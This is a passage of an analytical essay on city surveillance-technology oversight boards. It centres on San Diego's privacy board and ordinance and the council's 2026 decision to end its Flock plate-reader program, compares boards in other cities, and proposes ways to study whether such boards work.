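San Diego, meanwhile, had found that its own rules required it to review more than 300 technologies by September 2023. The council extended the deadline to September 2026, as StateScoop reported, and narrowed the definition of surveillance technology.

The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that by January 2024 only the streetlight cameras and plate readers had gone through the whole process, which took eight months. At that pace, reviewing 300 technologies one at a time would take 200 years. City officials blamed the delay on the ordinance's unclear wording, while some of the ordinance's supporters blamed the city, which hadn't produced a definitive list of its technologies or filled a vacant seat on the board.

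The council voted 6 to 2 to amend the ordinance again that month. Courthouse News reports that the changes exempted three things from the board's review: security cameras at public facilities, city employees' work on federal task forces, and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use. Exempting the cameras saved the board a lot of tedious work. The other two exemptions are harder to defend on those grounds, because residents who worry about immigration enforcement would probably want the board to review both.

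The board's leaders had written to the council in November 2023 to support changes that reduced paperwork. Anyanetu and Parsi (2023) said in *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance* that the board also wanted to do its own business more efficiently. A board can therefore welcome a narrower role and still object to the council's choice of which duties to remove.

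The board held no meetings between May and September 19, 2024. That July, police used the ordinance's exception for "exigent circumstances" to put cameras at 14 places in the Hillcrest neighborhood before the city's Pride celebration, and at nine places downtown before Comic-Con. Both events happen every summer, on dates the city knows months ahead. The police may have had real safety concerns, but they had plenty of time to ask for approval.

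### How San Diego dropped Flock

In December 2025, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, San Diego's council voted 5 to 3 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies. Tamrat reports that members did so despite learning of a data breach that had lasted almost three weeks. In June 2026, a majority again voted to continue the Flock contract.

Then council members began to change their minds. Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the plate readers several times, withdrew his support on October 13, saying that many residents feared the cameras were helping immigration agents. On October 21 the council's budget committee voted 4 to 0 to end the program. Kent Lee, a committee member who had voted for the readers the year before, cited civil liberties and the city's tight budget, according to *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock*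 (2026), a newspaper story reposted by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), an immigrant group that campaigned against the cameras.

Those votes made five out of nine, enough to end the program but not to override a veto from Mayor Todd Gloria, who wanted to keep the cameras. On November 12, McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* that the police had suspected an officer of a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim and had used Flock to track them both. The story led council member Raul Campillo, another supporter of the readers, to become the sixth vote. He said that this broke the public's trust and called for an immediate suspension. The mayor promised not to use his veto.

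On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0 to end the program, with two members absent. By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have turned off a fixed network of plate readers, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), another reposted newspaper story.

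That story gives much of the credit to the TRUST SD Coalition, a group of civil rights, immigrant and privacy organizations formed to fight the first streetlight cameras. The board's advice had been available since 2023, and several council members voted for the license plate readers after receiving it. They said they switched because of immigration enforcement, cost and police misuse, most of which they learned about or came to care about later.

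So the board probably had little to do with the final vote. It did put the risk of data sharing on the public record three years earlier, which may have helped the coalition make its case. But the news about immigration searches would have raised the same concern in a city without a privacy board.

The surveillance ordinance mattered more directly. It requires the council to review every approved technology once a year, and members can cancel one at that review. The council president moved the review from December to November 16 after the misuse story broke. Members could probably have found another way to cancel the contract, but the ordinance meant the police had to persuade the council again every year. Opponents lost in 2023 and 2025 but kept trying until they won, which is close to how Southerland hoped opponents would use these laws.

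Other California cities were abandoning Flock at the same time. Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that Albany's council let its Flock contract run out in September and rejected a Motorola replacement with fewer cameras. Mountain View ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its data without the police department's knowledge, according to a caption in Gokhale's *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Oakland, which has the country's best-known privacy commission, voted to expand its network. If boards were the main reason cities drop plate readers, Oakland would have been one of the cities most likely to drop them.

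### Boards with other powers

Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group writes an assessment of each tool's effects on civil liberties for the impact report that the city council reads. In 2024 most of its members opposed a police plan for street cameras and software to combine video with other data. The council approved the plan that October and voted to expand the camera program a year later. Seattle's council bought the technology despite written objections, as did the councils in Oakland and San Diego.

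Giving a board the final decision may not change the outcome, because its members may agree with the police or with the mayor who appointed them. Los Angeles has had such a board for decades. Its police commissioners, whom the mayor appoints, set policy for the department. In January 2021 they approved a facial recognition policy that almost everyone who submitted a comment had opposed.

Voters choose most of Detroit's police commissioners, so the city is a better test of whether an independent board would be stricter. The commissioners approved a facial recognition policy in September 2019, about two years after police began using the software. The policy banned live video searches and limited the software to serious crimes. In 2023, Detroit police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search pointed to her. In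 2024, the city settled a lawsuit over an earlier wrongful arrest by agreeing not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo lineup that followed directly from one.

The commissioners had written rules about when police could search, but Woodruff's arrest depended on what officers did with the result. Hotline workers in Allegheny County also decide separately what to do with a result. A board that wants to prevent wrongful arrests has to regulate both when police search and how they use what they find.

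England's West Midlands has an ethics committee that reviews the police force's data projects, including software that predicts crime. It advises the chief constable and the region's elected police commissioner, and can recommend that the force change or drop a project. Much of its work concerns tools that the force's own analysts are still building, so its members can ask which outcome a model predicts, or how many people it would wrongly flag, while the analysts can still change the model. San Diego's board, by contrast, couldn't find out which company would supply the plate readers. The West Midlands committee also reviews automated decision systems, while the American boards mostly review cameras.

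A board's membership matters as well as its powers. San Francisco's surveillance board had six city employees and one member of the public in 2022, according to Wray. City employees understand the technology and can get answers from colleagues, but may hesitate to embarrass another department. Volunteers can object more freely but have less time for the work, which can take up to 15 hours a month. In San Jose, five people left a similar task force in about four years, and members complained that it seldom met and that the city didn't consult them properly.

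### Why results are hard to compare

Comparing Oakland with a city without a board has the same problem as comparing cities with and without surveillance ordinances. Oakland created its commission after residents packed council meetings to oppose a surveillance center, and those residents might have won stricter rules even without the commission.

A board's minutes can mislead too. They leave out tools that police never asked for because they expected a hostile hearing. They can also make a board look more powerful than it was if, for example, police ask for a year of storage, expecting the board to cut it to the six months they wanted.

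Few departments measure what happens to residents. Oakland's police ran 204,750 searches in 2024 on CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records. The city's ordinance requires them to report the race of each person the tool affected. They told the commission that to do this they would have to examine tens of thousands of searches individually, and recommended that it waive the requirement. They also had not audited the system that year.

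Officers could take a random sample of 1,000 of the 204,750 searches and record who each search was about, why the officer ran it and whether it led to a stop or an arrest. Making them look up everyone's race for every search would be unreasonable, but a small team could review the sample in a few weeks. The commission would learn far more from it than from a report that there had been no complaints.

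Plate readers should be easier to study, because some of the harm is visible. In 2019 sheriff's deputies in a neighboring county drew their guns on Hofer and his brother after a camera wrongly identified their rental car as stolen. For every stop that follows a plate-reader alert, a department could record whether the alert was correct and whether officers drew their weapons. Oakland's board could compare the number of mistaken stops before and after it changed a rule, such as requiring officers to check the plate by eye before stopping a car.

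Researchers could study a larger group of cities by looking at older civilian oversight boards, which investigate complaints about police officers, but these are only loosely comparable to privacy boards. A complaint board deals with individual officers after something has gone wrong, and its findings can end someone's career, while a privacy board mostly reviews documents about equipment. Even strong evidence that complaint boards reduce unjustified arrests or shootings wouldn't show that privacy boards reduce harmful searches. Studying complaint boards would be more useful for learning which powers matter, such as whether boards that can demand records do better than boards that have to ask for them.

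### Drawing lots for the backlog

A city with a long list of unreviewed tools could run a much better study. San Diego had more than 300 technologies waiting for review and couldn't examine them all at once. It could have reviewed the few most urgent ones first and the rest in random order.

Suppose the board reviewed 60 randomly chosen tools in the first year while the other 240 waited. Because the choice was random, the two groups would be similar on average. At the end of the year, an auditor would record the same things for both groups: how long the city kept each tool's data, which outside agencies could see the data, and how many searches in a random sample broke the rules. If the reviewed tools had shorter storage periods and fewer improper searches, the review would be the most likely reason.

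The auditor would also need the first draft of every policy and a list of the tools that departments gave up. Without the list, the results would leave out any tool that a department quietly dropped to avoid a hearing. The auditor could prevent this by counting such a tool in its original group, as a reviewed tool that the city no longer uses.

The design has limits. Departments might fix tools that were still waiting in anticipation of review, which would make the board look less effective than it was. One city might also have too few mistaken stops and wrongful arrests in a year to compare. Several cities could use the same design and combine their results.

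The study also wouldn't show whether a city is better off having a board, since every tool in it would belong to a city with one. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving some of the tools to the board and others to city staff with the same questionnaire and access to records. If staff found as many problems and departments fixed as many of them, the city could have staff do the reviews instead of volunteers. If only the board's reviews led to changes, that would be good evidence for having outsiders do the work.
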